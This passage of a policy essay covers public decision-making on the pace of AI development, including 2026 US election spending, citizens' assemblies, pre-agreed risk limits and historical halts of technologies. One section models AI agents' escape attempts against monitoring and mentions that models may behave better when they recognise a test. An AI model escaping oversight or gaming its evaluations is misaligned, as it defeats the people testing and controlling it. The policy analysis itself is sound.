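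The strongest proposal in the other direction is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until the government has safety rules, and create a cabinet-level agency. The Act would amount to authorisation by elected representatives if Congress alone could lift the ban. Sanders also wants a national moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI less directly by limiting computing power.

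### The midterm elections of 2026

On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of the House of Representatives, after a campaign in which AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups whose funders include Andreessen and OpenAI's Brockman, wants a light national rule that overrides state laws, and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main group had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

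Forty-one of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, as did ten of Public First's 17. The comparison is misleading because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, according to which the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future often lost when it took risks. For example, Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, although groups linked to the network had spent $4.8 million supporting her (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

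The network's best-known success was the defeat of Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain the result. The defeat may still have frightened other politicians, who could not know whether anyone would spend as much to defend them. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

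Some of the winners claim a mandate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote Casar, who called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and said that the new House majority must make protection from AI billionaires a top priority. A Republican lobbyist told them that the message about beating China had not resonated where it needed to. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, including in races where nobody talked much about AI, so it is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed.

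The evidence on how much voters cared about AI is mixed. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS summed up the polls as showing that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. But in an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Both findings can be true, because a voter can consider an issue a major factor and still rank several others above it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and anger about data centres has less to do with abstract fears than with electricity bills, according to HR NEWS. Some of the 56 per cent may therefore have been voting on their bills rather than expressing a view on superintelligence.

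The low priority voters give AI matters because politicians respond to the votes an issue might change. Suppose that 64 per cent of voters want AI slowed and 8 per cent want it faster, as the AP-NORC figures roughly suggest. If one in ten of the first group would switch parties over it, those switchers make up 6.4 per cent of the electorate. If nine in ten of the second group would, they make up 7.2 per cent, and a politician would gain votes by siding with the smaller group. If the exit poll is even roughly right, a politician would now gain votes by siding with the majority. A law would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses.

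### If an elected government chooses speed

The argument that the United States has followed the democratic process on AI starts with the difference between a poll and an election. A person answering a poll can want AI to slow down and also want to beat China without reconciling the two, but a government has to reconcile them. Elections are also open to every citizen and their results are binding, while a poll's results depend partly on who wrote the question. Trump was also open about his views. His party's 2024 platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and he repealed it on his first day in office. Voters can punish his party if they regret that choice, and they punished it in November 2026.

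This is a good argument, and opponents of the policy tend to dismiss it too quickly. Democracies do many things that most people oppose in polls. The British politician Edmund Burke told his voters in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement as well as his work, and few people would want a government that changed its policy on vaccines or war with every survey.

But winning an election does not show that most voters support the winner's policy on AI. Suppose two parties disagree about AI, taxes and immigration, and everyone votes for the party they agree with on at least two of the three. The table shows which party each group of voters agrees with on each issue.

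| Share of voters | AI | Taxes | Immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | A | B | A |
| 20% | A | B | A | A |
| 20% | B | A | A | A |
| 40% | B | B | B | B |

A party can win 60 per cent of the vote even though 60 per cent of voters prefer its rival's policy on AI, on taxes and on immigration. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It undermines any claim to a mandate from a general election, and applies equally to Casar's claim about 2026 and to any claim that Americans voted for faster AI development in 2024.

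A defender of the government can accept this and reply that elections authorise people to govern, not particular policies. Most laws get their legitimacy this way, and the same argument would apply to officials who slowed AI against the public's wishes. If the new Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and polls later turned against it, the ban would still be legitimate until voters elected a Congress that repealed it. Anyone who now calls Trump's policy undemocratic because 64 per cent of people think AI is moving too fast would have to call that ban undemocratic too.

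The reply is weaker when the next government cannot undo what this one has done. Many democracies require more than an ordinary majority for changes that are hard to reverse. Amending the US constitution, for example, takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. If a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would bind later voters more tightly than any amendment, it is odd to require less agreement before building one. A slowdown is easier to repeal, so it needs less justification on this ground, though repeal would come too late for people who had died waiting for a cure.

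Voters also have to know roughly what they are choosing. The Intrinsic Perspective (2026) concedes that political inaction on AI was justifiable while claims about AI's abilities were still uncertain, but argues that the events of summer 2026 removed that excuse. If so, any policy voters endorsed in 2024 was for a different situation. Voters could judge again in the midterms, but METR's redacted report on Anthropic came out two days after the polls closed. The same standard would apply to officials who slowed AI because of classified warnings they refused to publish. They might be right to act in an emergency, but they could not claim public agreement until the public had seen their reasons.

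Lobbying is a weaker objection than it first appears. Companies that want faster AI development have spent heavily to get it, and they have access to the president that ordinary voters lack. But Anthropic has spent heavily too, and if Congress adopted the speed limits it favors, its rivals would say that a competitor had bought the law. What matters in both cases is whether politicians would have decided differently without the money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect state laws, which suggests that the industry cannot simply buy what it wants. It seems that it rarely needs to, since there is no federal limit on pace and blocking a law in Congress is much easier than passing one.

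Even a perfect American election would exclude people in other countries, and the surveys from China and India make it doubtful that a US president could claim to speak for them in choosing either speed or delay.

As an elected president, Trump therefore has the right to oppose new limits on AI, but that does not mean the public has authorised the companies to build superintelligence. No legislature has decided that question. The present pace results from Congress passing nothing, and 41 senators are enough to block a bill. If members of Congress saw the unredacted evidence, debated the ban in public and voted it down, the companies would have a much better claim to permission than the 2024 election gave them. If Congress passed the ban instead, the companies would have an equally strong reason to stop.

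## How a public decision on pace could be made and enforced

If Congress voted to slow AI down, the vote by itself would not settle which training runs must stop or how officials would check that they had stopped. Someone has to choose the question, weigh the answers and decide. Someone then has to turn the decision into a rule, check that companies obey it and update it when it goes out of date. Polls can't do this, because they provide "only broad indicators" of how people would judge a proposal (Frazier, 2026, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*).

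A legislature could make the decision or delegate it to an agency. Voters could make it in a referendum, or a citizens' assembly could deliberate on it.

| Step | Legislature | Agency | Referendum | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Party leaders and committees | The legislature that created it | The government or petitioners | Whoever convenes it |
| Who deliberates | Members, after hearings and lobbying | Expert staff | Anyone who follows the campaign | A few dozen to a few hundred people |
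| Who decides | A majority, often subject to a veto | The agency's heads | The voters | Usually somebody else |
| What results | A general law | Detailed rules | Yes or no to a fixed text | Recommendations with reasons |
| Who checks compliance | An agency and the courts | Its own inspectors | An agency and the courts | An agency, if the result becomes law |
| How it changes | Another law | A new rule | Often another vote | Another assembly |

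*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that any arrangement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. None of the four easily meets all three requirements alone. An agency can publish its reasons, but its staff do not resemble the population. An assembly's members do, but voters can't remove them if they decide badly. Most serious proposals therefore combine several bodies.

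### Choosing the question

Whoever writes the question for a public decision can settle much of the answer. In Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would slow down no further than America's lead over China allows, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). A public body asked only how to carry out this plan could choose how to slow AI but not a longer delay.

Referendums have a similar problem, because voters must accept or reject a fixed text. A voter who would support a two-year pause but not an indefinite ban can't express that if only the ban is on the ballot. The United States also has no national referendum. California lets petitioners put laws to a state vote, and several frontier developers have their headquarters there, but they could move their training elsewhere.

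Whoever convenes a citizens' assembly writes its remit, the question it must answer. Companies have asked the public how chatbots should behave, but a company has little reason to ask whether it should build the next one. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) describes a possible remedy, an expert body with money to commission public deliberation on AI. The body could use existing assemblies, such as by asking a standing assembly on climate change to consider AI's environmental effects. Companies would then no longer set the agenda, but the experts would have a good deal of power over it.

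### Getting a decision that binds

The legislature has the clearest authority to bind companies, but in the United States it also faces the most obstacles. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. If they all supported an AI bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. If Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would require 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a strong bill could get 60 Senate votes but probably not enough votes to override a veto.

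He is more hopeful about narrower measures. For example, Congress could forbid companies from training more powerful models until they had secured their existing ones against Chinese theft. Supporters could defend that as protection against a rival, though it would also delay any company that was slow to improve its security. Congress might also add AI rules to bills it has to pass anyway.

An agency could respond to changes in the technology without a new vote each time. In 2023 Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress to create one like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Landemore, Sorota and Tang responded in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* by proposing a role for citizens chosen by lot. A legislature would still have to create the agency, and a president who opposed its work could appoint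 people who agreed with him.

A turnout requirement can prevent a referendum result from being binding. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but a result bound the company only if 30 per cent of active users voted. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, writes that the effort failed because of low turnout. In December 2012, about 670,000 of roughly a billion users voted. Nearly nine in ten of them opposed changes that included ending the votes, and Facebook ended the votes anyway. States can hold votes with far higher turnout, but a turnout requirement would still give opponents of a limit on AI a reason not to vote.

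Citizens' assemblies have had mixed success. Ireland's recommended legalising abortion, and voters removed the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but he rejected some of them and parliament weakened others. Taiwan used an assembly to write rules about AI. In 2024 the government sent random phone numbers 200,000 text messages about fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). Tang says that 447 people, chosen by lot from the volunteers, deliberated online, that 85 per cent of them agreed on measures such as making platforms liable for losses, and that the law passed with support from several parties. A limit on frontier AI would have much stronger opponents than these measures did, since hardly anyone defends fraud.

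### What to ask of an assembly

Lay people do not have to take every decision about AI. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August 2026, divides the work into four tasks:

- **Setting values.** An assembly is well suited to deciding what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept. Members need time to think about this, and nobody has to diagnose an emergency while they do.
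- **Diagnosing incidents.** When an AI agent escapes, someone must quickly work out how. This takes specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a large group could help someone repeat the escape.
- **Choosing an emergency response.** Officials may have to act within hours, so an assembly cannot choose each response. But it can meet beforehand and decide what officials may do.
- **Reviewing conduct.** Afterwards, an assembly can judge whether institutions kept to the norms that the public had accepted. It can take its time again, and its members are not judging their own work.

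This division answers much of the worry that ordinary people know too little about AI, because they would mainly be making judgements of value. The tasks do overlap, since members of a review have to know whether a company could have foreseen an escape, and they will depend on experts to explain the diagnosis. Lay people have handled such evidence before. *When the Future Came to City Hall* (Observer, 2026) describes a review board of residents that recommended safeguards for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

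### Landemore's three tiers

In August 2026, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposed consulting most of the world in three tiers. Because time may be short, she would start with the AI companies, whose chatbots can reach hundreds of millions of people within a week. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users. With more time, she would prefer to begin with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible.

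Chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would then combine the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI within months. The draft could show where regions disagree, instead of averaging their opinions.

In the next tier, people would deliberate with one another online in real time, with AI systems running the discussions. The participants would correct the draft and replace parts of it. Finally, countries and towns would hold their own assemblies, ideally together with referendums, and send the results to a global citizens' assembly. That assembly could ratify the text, amend it or write a new one. Landemore thinks the United Nations would be the natural body to convene it.

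The text would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. She admits that many signatories violate the Declaration every day. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips.

Starting with the companies is the weakest part of the plan, because people who use chatbots are not representative of humanity and the models that summarise their answers are themselves biased. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than any society. An essay series by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy includes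 a related criticism of AI simulations that replace real citizens. Landemore's later tiers are meant to correct such errors.

She also answers that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations amended them instead of throwing them out. That is a good defence of an imperfect start if people can still correct it later, but it would not help if someone built an irreversible superintelligence on the authority of the first draft. Her questions are also about what AI is for, so the constitution might not limit AI's pace at all.

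### An assembly on pace and a council on values

Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly on pace the following month. It would be independent of both frontier developers and national governments, so that each rival could trust it to confirm that the others were slowing down.

Its independence would make it more credible but leave it without power. In a stag hunt its recommendation might be enough, but a government that wanted to race regardless could ignore it. The organisers would also have to ensure that participants from China and other authoritarian countries could speak freely, and that no government chose these participants.

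*Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang says that most people will never be invited to such an assembly and so need other ways to take part.

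Frazier proposes a more modest scheme that would need only the US government. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. It would choose three constitutions, the documents companies use to train values and rules into their models. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures could submit drafts for it to consider. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three chosen constitutions.

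The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would check the submissions for serious risks and report how models trained on each constitution behaved. Because AI could change a great deal during a two-year term, the Center could call the council back if advances in AI made a constitution inadequate.

Frazier's council would change how models behave rather than how quickly companies improve them. But the government could attach a limit on pace to federal contracts in the same way. Companies would then have a reason to obey without a law requiring it. However, a company that expected to earn more by being first than by selling to the government would give up the contracts.

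### How much power has moved

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers six Democracy Levels for judging such schemes. The levels measure how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The idea comes from the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a car does itself. The table applies the Democracy Levels to the decision to start a large training run.

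| Level | Who has the power |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone. |
| 1 | An assembly advises when the company asks it to. |
| 2 | An assembly writes a rule, which takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed beforehand. |
| 3 | The assembly's rule binds the company. |
| 4 | A condition fixed beforehand, such as a plan for a new model, automatically starts a binding process. |
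| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place. |

In this dispute, "consultation" means level 1. Public control over pace needs at least level 3, and probably level 4, because at level 3 the company can still avoid a binding decision by never asking for one. Companies can be at different levels for different decisions, so a company that lets the public write its chatbot's rules may still decide its pace alone.

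Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a process is risky if its members are uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. The organisation giving up that power must also be able to bind itself, legally or technically. Otherwise it can take the power back, as Facebook did.

### What the company trials did

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which began in 2023, chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test ways of asking the public about AI's behaviour. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions. Landemore, who advised the programme, says the programme always fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

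Anthropic went a step further that year with Collective Constitutional AI. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic merged duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. In some areas that model gave less biased answers than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. The trial was at level 1 because the public's answers informed Anthropic but did not bind it.

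In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries, in a single week, how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. This showed that it could consult the public quickly, but it did not do so for its most important document, the new constitution it published in January 2026. A small internal team wrote the constitution, with comments from outside experts and from the model itself.

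Meta's first Community Forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Its later forums on chatbots showed that people change their minds when they deliberate, but participants had no power over what Meta built.

These trials are good evidence that companies can consult large numbers of people reasonably quickly. They provide little evidence of how a company would react to an answer that cost it money, because no company had to accept the results. None of the trials included a question to the public about how fast AI should advance.

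### A limit agreed in advance

Altman recently said that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Under a rule agreed in advance, the public would decide how much risk to accept, and officials would act when a measurement showed that a company had exceeded that limit. Officials could respond quickly because most of the deliberation would take place before the danger arose.

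Suppose an assembly decides that each company may run at most a 1 per cent chance a year that one of its AI agents escapes onto the open internet, and the legislature makes this law. Officials then have to turn the limit into something they can test. One company plans to give its newest model 1,000 long tasks a year, and experts estimate that its monitoring stops 99 per cent of escape attempts. If the model attempts to escape in a share *a* of its tasks, the yearly chance of an escape is about

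1,000 × a × 0.01 = 10a

This stays below 1 per cent if *a* is below 1 in 1,000, which becomes the threshold.

Officials give the model 3,000 test tasks. If it never tries to escape, they can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the threshold, because a model that tried once in every 1,000 tasks would have a 5 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without an attempt. A company whose model passes may start training the next one. If the model fails, the company must first fix the problem and the model must pass a new test. Each company's pace would therefore depend on how quickly it made its models safer, and nobody would have to choose a speed for the whole industry.

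The rule would sometimes stop a company unnecessarily, because a model ten times safer than the threshold would still make at least one attempt in 3,000 tasks about a quarter of the time. If officials instead used 30,000 tasks and allowed up to 20 attempts, they would have at least the same confidence and would almost never stop the safer model. They would also have to prevent companies from retaking the test until they passed by chance. A model exactly at the threshold has a better than even chance of passing the 3,000-task test at least once in 14 tries.

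Mistaken assumptions would be more dangerous. If the monitoring stopped only 90 per cent of escape attempts, a model that had passed would still have an almost 10 per cent chance of escaping each year. The same would be true if the company gave the model 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000. A model might also behave better when it recognised a test. And the rule covers only escapes, which officials can look for in tests. They cannot test how often a superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, so the public would have to set limits on warning signs and accept some doubt about how well those signs predict one.

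The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's, and a company can also change its own threshold.

The assembly could also decide in advance what happens after a failure. For example, it might let officials halt a company's training for 60 days, after which only the legislature could extend the halt. Officials would have enough time to investigate but could not make the halt permanent on their own. The assembly would later review whether they had used this power properly.

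### Ways to slow development, and how they fail

Officials can enforce a limit on pace only if they can stop some part of AI development. They could require a licence for every training run above a certain size. The licence could require companies to secure their existing models before training new ones, as Wiblin suggests. But the size of a run is a poor measure of how capable the resulting model will be. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, after two years a run just under the size limit could match what originally took a run about nine times the limit. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and more small companies and universities would gradually need licences. A licence for training also wouldn't stop a company from using its existing models to do research.

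Governments could limit computing power. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5, so a US limit would cover most of it. But the same chips can train a frontier model or help a hospital read scans. A company that could not get more chips might use the ones it had to train its next model and serve fewer customers, in which case the limit would slow adoption more than development. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary on the employees' statement of July 2026, objects that there is no way to slow only the frightening parts of AI. That is a fair criticism of limits on computing power, but less so of rules on a particular model's behaviour.

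Permits for new data centres are easier to enforce, because buildings of that size are hard to hide. They take effect slowly, since refusing a permit does not affect existing data centres. Local officials also decide on them for local reasons, such as electricity bills and noise, so the total computing power available would depend little on how much risk the public accepts.

Evaluators inside the companies could see things that the other methods miss, including how much research AI is doing. They can now report what they find, and a law could also let them halt a training run. But an evaluator who did so might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars because of an uncertain test. Evaluators with this power would need an employer other than the company, protection from lawsuits and a quick appeals process to correct their mistakes. Even then, those who work beside a company's staff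 for years may come to share their outlook. *Dossier* raises the opposite concern, that the people who signed the statement would staff any committee on pace because experts who opposed it would refuse to join. A legislature could reduce both dangers by rotating evaluators between companies and having a public body set the acceptable level of risk.

These methods would work better together. Officials would know from the licences which training runs to watch, evaluators would tell them what was happening inside the company, and control over chips would make it harder to train a model in secret.

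### Changing the rule later

A limit on pace will probably need frequent revision. An agency can usually change its own rules faster than a legislature can pass a law, but it also has the most contact with the industry that wants them changed. Laws passed by referendum can be especially hard to change. In California, legislators generally cannot amend a law that voters passed through a ballot initiative unless the law allows it or voters agree. That would protect a limit from lobbyists, but it would also make a badly chosen limit harder to fix.

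Rules could be written to expire. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that an assembly's decision might bind a company for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. But in a divided Congress, opponents could then end the rule just by blocking its renewal. It would be safer to set a date by which the legislature must vote on a new limit, and to keep the old one in force until it does.

### Does the talk of democracy replace a plan?

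DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation could slow things down just enough for a decision to be legitimate and safe, so its slowness, which is many people's first objection, may be part of the point. But deliberation can slow companies down only if they have to wait for the result. Landemore's consultation could produce a draft in months, and a limit agreed in advance could take effect within days of a failed test, so mainly the first decision has to be slow.

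Frazier calls token public engagement "participation washing". It is a danger when a company runs the process, since the company can publicise the answers it likes and ignore the rest. Cynics dismiss the whole discussion of AI and democracy as window-dressing. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* disagrees, because many people at conferences on the subject sincerely believe in it. The essay blames the companies' profit model for how little they have put into practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on the subject has concentrated too much on random selection and deliberation, and that these ideas have shaped the work that AI companies fund. A small group that discusses politely and then goes home is easier for a company to accept than a union, a protest movement or a hostile legislature, which can keep up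 the pressure after the discussion ends.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (December 2026) criticizes "handoverism", his name for planning to let AIs take charge. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know this is deeply unwanted but have no better solution, so they speak of "doing something democratic" and hope that people, helped by wiser AIs, will work something out. He calls this having no plan at all. He also discusses an alternative from Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AIs to keep dangerous ones in check. That would require capping the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz observes that Barak does not know a good way to set or implement a cap.

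If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a vote will not produce a method, and a company that promises a democratic future without saying who would decide what has promised very little. But the public can still refuse a risk that nobody knows how to reduce. A test, such as one for escapes, can hold companies back without anyone calculating the ideal speed.

Mowshowitz thinks that every plan except not building superintelligent AIs is either handoverism or at least as doomed. A legislature could ban building them without an assembly or a new theory of democracy. Its inspectors would still need to recognise an attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and have the power to stop it.

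## When publics slowed a technology before

Many people in the industry doubt that any law could stop companies from building superintelligence. According to The Guardian, perhaps their most common reply to critics is that AGI is inevitable, because it is too useful not to build and someone less responsible would build it anyway. The manifesto of effective accelerationism says the engine of progress "cannot be stopped". O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that companies and investors create this inevitability by choosing where to put money and attention. He thinks executives who say that nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) also rejects the claim that AGI is inevitable and blames it for many bad arguments about AI.

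If the claim is that public decisions never slow a technology, history refutes it.

| Case | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts | City council, 5 to 4, July 1976 | The riskier experiments | Seven months |
| American supersonic airliner | US Senate, 51 to 46, March 1971, after a similar vote in the House | Federal money for the prototypes | For good |
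| Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria | Voters, 50.5% to 49.5%, November 1978 | A finished plant of about 700 megawatts | For good |
| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland | Voters, 55.7% to 44.3%, November 2005 | Commercial growing | Until at least the end of 2030 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Parliament, 513 to 79, June 2011 | All 17 reactors, the last in 2023 | For good, so far |

The public got its way in all five cases, so these cases can't show how often such attempts succeed. They are more useful for understanding the downsides of a halt and what makes it last.

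### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

In 1974, biologists themselves postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms. The following year, they agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. The same criticism would also apply to the AI companies' pauses of 2026.

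When Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old enemy of the university, called public hearings. The city council voted for a three-month moratorium. It covered only experiments in the two most dangerous classes under federal guidelines, so other genetic work at Harvard and MIT continued. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by radical scientists who wanted a much wider halt, complained that this supposedly safer work might be just as dangerous. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the council later extended the moratorium by three months, then by another 30 days instead of the 90 Vellucci wanted.

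Meanwhile a board of residents studied the danger. The city manager had decided against a board of supporters and opponents, partly because of the problem of "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation", as he wrote to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). The members included a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, according to Cambridge Day, and none had done biological research. They heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*).

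The council made those rules law in February 1977. It rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, prohibited the most dangerous class of experiment and created a five-member committee to oversee the rest, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

Harvard lost a gifted scientist because of the moratorium. Tom Maniatis had just become an assistant professor there, but he never moved into his laboratory and went to Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island instead (Harvard University's *Tom Maniatis*). When the moratorium ended, Harvard still lacked the secure facilities his experiments required, so he accepted a post at Caltech in 1977, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Following a different track*. His work on copying genes became a foundation of the biotechnology industry. Cambridge was without him for a time, but this did little harm to science because he could work elsewhere.

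The city also kept the industry. In 1981 the council voted 8 to 1 to extend the rules to private firms, while the young company Biogen was planning to move in (The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). In *Consensus from Controversy*, Feldman and Lowe (2008) call the ordinance the most restrictive in the country but find that it created a friendly environment for business. The historian Robin Scheffler's explanation is that lenders and property developers needed to know that long-term investments in laboratories were safe (MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*). Having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too, so it would be rash to conclude that strict rules attract companies.

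The board made a good decision given what was known. The evidence favoured the scientists, and a permanent ban would have prevented a great deal of medical progress while adding little safety. But the geneticist George Church, who took part in the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was both overblown and "under blown". People argued about microbes escaping by accident and ignored the possibility of someone engineering a dangerous one on purpose.

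### An airliner, a power station and a crop

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were building Concorde, the Soviet Union had its own design, and supporters warned that America would fall behind. Opponents objected to the cost and the noise. When the air force flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the sonic booms. Congress ended the funding after the government had spent about a billion dollars, and Boeing laid off thousands of workers.

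Congress judged well. Prominent economists had told it that the aircraft would lose money, and Concorde's history suggests they were right. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought any, and the two governments never recovered its development costs. Boeing continued to sell slower aircraft worldwide. Some opponents also feared damage to the ozone layer, but the evidence for that was much thinner in 1971.

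Congress stopped Boeing's supersonic airliner by withdrawing public money. Boeing could legally have continued with private money, but no investor wanted to pay for it. AI companies raise enormous sums from investors, so withdrawing public money would hardly slow them.

Austria held a referendum on nuclear power only after finishing its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Voters rejected it by fewer than 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power stations a month later and put the ban into the constitution in 1999. The unused plant cost about 14 billion schillings, or roughly a billion euros, including upkeep until 1985, and holding the vote before construction would have saved most of that money.

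It is harder to say whether Austrians judged well. They had good reason to worry about the plant's waste, since the government had found nowhere to put it. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people probably voted against him rather than the plant. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania five months later seemed to vindicate the vote, though researchers have not shown that it killed anyone. Coal smoke does kill people, and Austrian utilities built a station near Zwentendorf that burned coal for about three decades.

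Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially, against the advice of their government. Every canton voted in favour. Research remained legal, and the government paid for a national programme to study the risks and benefits. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the crops themselves, but that Swiss farmers would gain little money from growing them.

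The original vote was reasonable, since waiting did little harm and the country used the time to learn. The extensions are harder to defend as a response to evidence. Parliament has renewed the moratorium five times, mostly after the programme produced reassuring results, so a five-year pause will have lasted at least 25 years. This is a precedent for Bostrom's worry that a temporary delay to AI could become permanent. The exemption for research was also less useful than it sounds. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that for every euro researchers spent on field trials, they and the authorities spent another €1.26 on security, safety measures and supervision, largely because opponents had attacked the plants.

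### The deaths from closing Germany's reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best evidence that slowing a technology can kill people. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the government shut eight of them almost at once, and by the end of June parliament had voted to close the rest.

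In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used machine learning and hourly records of each power plant's output to predict what each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. Comparing these predictions with actual output, they found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the nuclear power. They then estimated how much extra pollution people had breathed and how many had died from it.

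Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha first put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about 12 billion dollars a year, with more than 70 per cent of it from air pollution deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply a value of nearly 8 million dollars for each life lost, and using a lower value would make the total much lower. In the published version (2022), they gave a range of 3 to 8 billion euros a year. They concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

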